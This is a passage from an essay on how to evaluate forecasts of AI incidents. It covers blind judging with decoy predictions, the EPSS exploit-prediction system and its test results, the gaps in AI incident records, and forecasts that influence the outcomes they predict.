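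People who judge predictions when they already know what happened tend to find matches between the two. Luu quotes an account in which Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted disease from overcrowding or starvation, later claimed to have foreseen the rise of AIDS. Ehrlich had also said in 1971 that he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. When it still existed, he replied that the English were "having all kinds of problems, just like everybody else".

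When the list of incidents is long, a lenient judge can match most predictions by chance. Suppose a judge would accept one incident in 200 as a match for a typical prediction. Among 466 incidents, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.995⁴⁶⁶, or 90%. A stricter judge who accepted one in 2,000 would find a match only 21% of the time. The forecaster's apparent precision could therefore depend more on how strict the judge is than on how good the forecasts are.

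Blind judging with decoys can correct this:

1. In January, the forecaster seals a list of predictions written in a standard format.
2. On the same day, someone else writes decoys that are just as specific, for example by asking a language model for likely AI failures or by swapping the companies and harms in the real predictions.
3. In July, an organiser mixes the two lists and removes the names.
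4. At least two judges, working separately, compare every prediction with the incidents under written rules.
5. The organiser reveals which predictions were real and compares the two match rates.

A lenient judge will count more decoys as matches, as well as more real predictions. If 12 of 20 real predictions match but so do 8 of 20 decoys, the forecaster's advantage is 20 percentage points, which is much less impressive than a precision of 60%. That advantage is also only 1.3 standard errors from zero. Decoys are easy to produce, but even an unlimited supply would raise this only to 1.8, because there are only 20 real predictions.

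The decoys have to come from the same date as the real list. Paleka and colleagues describe forecasting questions that researchers generated from later news reports, including one about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have asked that beforehand. Simple classifiers could use such clues to answer over 80% of the set's yes-or-no questions correctly. Decoys written in July could contain similar clues.

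Blinding can fail because judges may recognise a famous commentator's prediction, and weak decoys make any forecaster look good. With 40 predictions and 466 incidents, there are 18,640 pairs to compare, so the organiser might need a language model to make a shortlist. The judges can also compare the predictions with incidents from the previous year. If they match those equally well, the forecaster may only have described the kinds of failure that always happen.

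### Routine forecasts of software attacks

Computer security has a much more regular way of forecasting incidents. A public catalogue gives each known software flaw a number, and most companies have far more flaws than they can fix. For each flaw, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) publishes a daily estimate of the probability that sensors will detect an attempt to attack it within the next 30 days.

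In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) tested the third version on about 192,000 flaws. They trained it on data up to October 2022, made forecasts for 1 December, and compared them with the attacks of the next 30 days. They measured precision, which they call "efficiency", and recall, which they call "coverage".

| Which flaws to fix | Share of all flaws | Precision | Recall |
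|---|---|---|---|
| Severity score of at least 9.7 out of 10 | 13.7% | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| On the US government's list of flaws known to have been attacked | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |
| EPSS version 2 gives at least 16% | 4.0% | 45.5% | 44.8% |
| EPSS version 3 gives at least 36% | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |

The researchers also report a Brier score of 0.0162, which they call very low. But attackers targeted only about 4% of the flaws that month, so a forecast of 4% for every flaw would have scored about 0.04. The skill score against that baseline is about 0.6, which is still excellent.

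They didn't test the "same as last period" rule, which might predict well here. Their records contain 6.4 million pairs of a flaw and a date on which someone attacked it, but only 12,243 different flaws. The average attacked flaw was therefore attacked on more than 500 days, so last month's targets are probably a good guide to this month's.

EPSS has since improved. The figures come from Empirical Security, which helps build EPSS and sells support for it. *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that the fourth version found about three-quarters of the attacked flaws with a precision of 47%, while a rule based on severity had a precision of 6% at the same recall. *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives the fifth version, released in June 2026, a score of 0.633 for ranking attacked flaws above the rest. The fourth version scored 0.514 on the same data, and a random guess would score about 0.025.

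An outside test was less favourable. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that of the 1,226 flaws on the government's list of known attacks, only 19.9% had scored 50% or more in any monthly snapshot before they were listed, and 22.4% had no score at all. Anyone who fixed only flaws with scores that high would have missed most of these before they were listed. This doesn't show that the probabilities were wrong, because a study that includes only attacked flaws can measure recall but not calibration. Many of the snapshots also came from the two earliest versions. *Ties at the Top* (2026) points out that the list is an imperfect record, because it gives the date of listing rather than of the first attack, and a flaw's absence from it doesn't prove that nobody attacked it.

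Records of AI incidents lack most of what makes these tests possible.

| | EPSS | AI incident records |
|---|---|---|
| Possible causes of incidents | More than 318,000 numbered flaws | No complete list; the AI Vulnerability Database shows 40 entries |
| New evidence each month | Attacks on about 12,000 flaws | About 39 incidents in the AI Incident Database |
| Method of detection | Network sensors | Mainly press reports |
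| Cases in which nothing happened | Included | Missing |
| Details of each case | 1,477 variables in version 3 | A few core facts, with optional categories that Krawczyk and colleagues found inconsistently filled in |

The lack of data on non-events is probably the worst gap, because nobody can calculate how often a type of product fails from a list that contains only failures. Someone could start to fill it by choosing 200 widely used AI products and forecasting every month whether the AI Incident Database will add an incident involving each one. That would produce 2,400 forecasts a year, and most would resolve as "no". Many would be correlated, but there would be enough to test calibration.

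EPSS forecasts which flaws somebody will try to exploit, though, which is much easier than forecasting which AI failures will hurt people or embarrass a company. It counts any recorded attempt, even a failed one, and Jacobs and colleagues can't separate criminals' attempts from researchers' tests. Their sensors also detect only attacks they are programmed to recognise.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

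All these scores assume that publishing a forecast doesn't affect the event, but critics can object that it often might. If a forecaster warns that a company's agent will leak customers' data, the company may fix the fault, and a useful warning then counts as a miss. Or a journalist or security tester may look for the leak and find one that would have stayed unnoticed, so the forecast counts as a hit. Jacobs and colleagues raise a similar worry about EPSS, that attackers could switch to flaws with low scores because defenders neglect them. They knew of no evidence that this had happened.

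Publishing only a hash of the forecast until the deadline prevents both reactions, but it also prevents anyone from acting on the warning. It would be wrong to let people come to harm for the sake of a clean score, so a forecaster who knows about a specific fault should privately tell the company, which may then fix it.

A forecaster can also make the forecast conditional: "If the company has not restricted the agent's access by 1 March, there is a 40% probability of a leak by 30 June." If the company restricts access in time, the forecast is void, so the forecaster is not unfairly charged with a miss. But companies will probably fix the most obvious faults first, so the forecasts that remain may not be typical. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a company has changed anything.

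Forecasters can also include the expected reaction in the probability. Suppose a leak has a 50% chance if the company does nothing and a 5% chance if it fixes the fault. Suppose also that the company takes forecasts so seriously that a published probability of q gives a chance q of a fix. The probability of a leak is then

0.5(1 − q) + 0.05q = 0.5 − 0.45q

which equals q when q is about 34%. A forecaster who publishes 34% can therefore be calibrated even though the forecast changes the outcome. Real forecasters would have to guess how the company will respond, and most companies probably won't notice a forecast on a little-read blog.

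The resolution criteria can require harm to an ordinary user and exclude failures that testers or anyone else provoked on purpose. These criteria also stop forecasters from causing the failures they predicted. But they don't exclude a real leak that a journalist found only because of the forecast, and nobody may know what prompted the search.

To measure the effect of publication, a forecaster could publish a random half of the list and seal the rest. If 30% of the sealed predictions came true but only 10% of the published ones, that would suggest publication had helped prevent failures. With 20 predictions in each half, however, the difference would be only about 1.6 standard errors.
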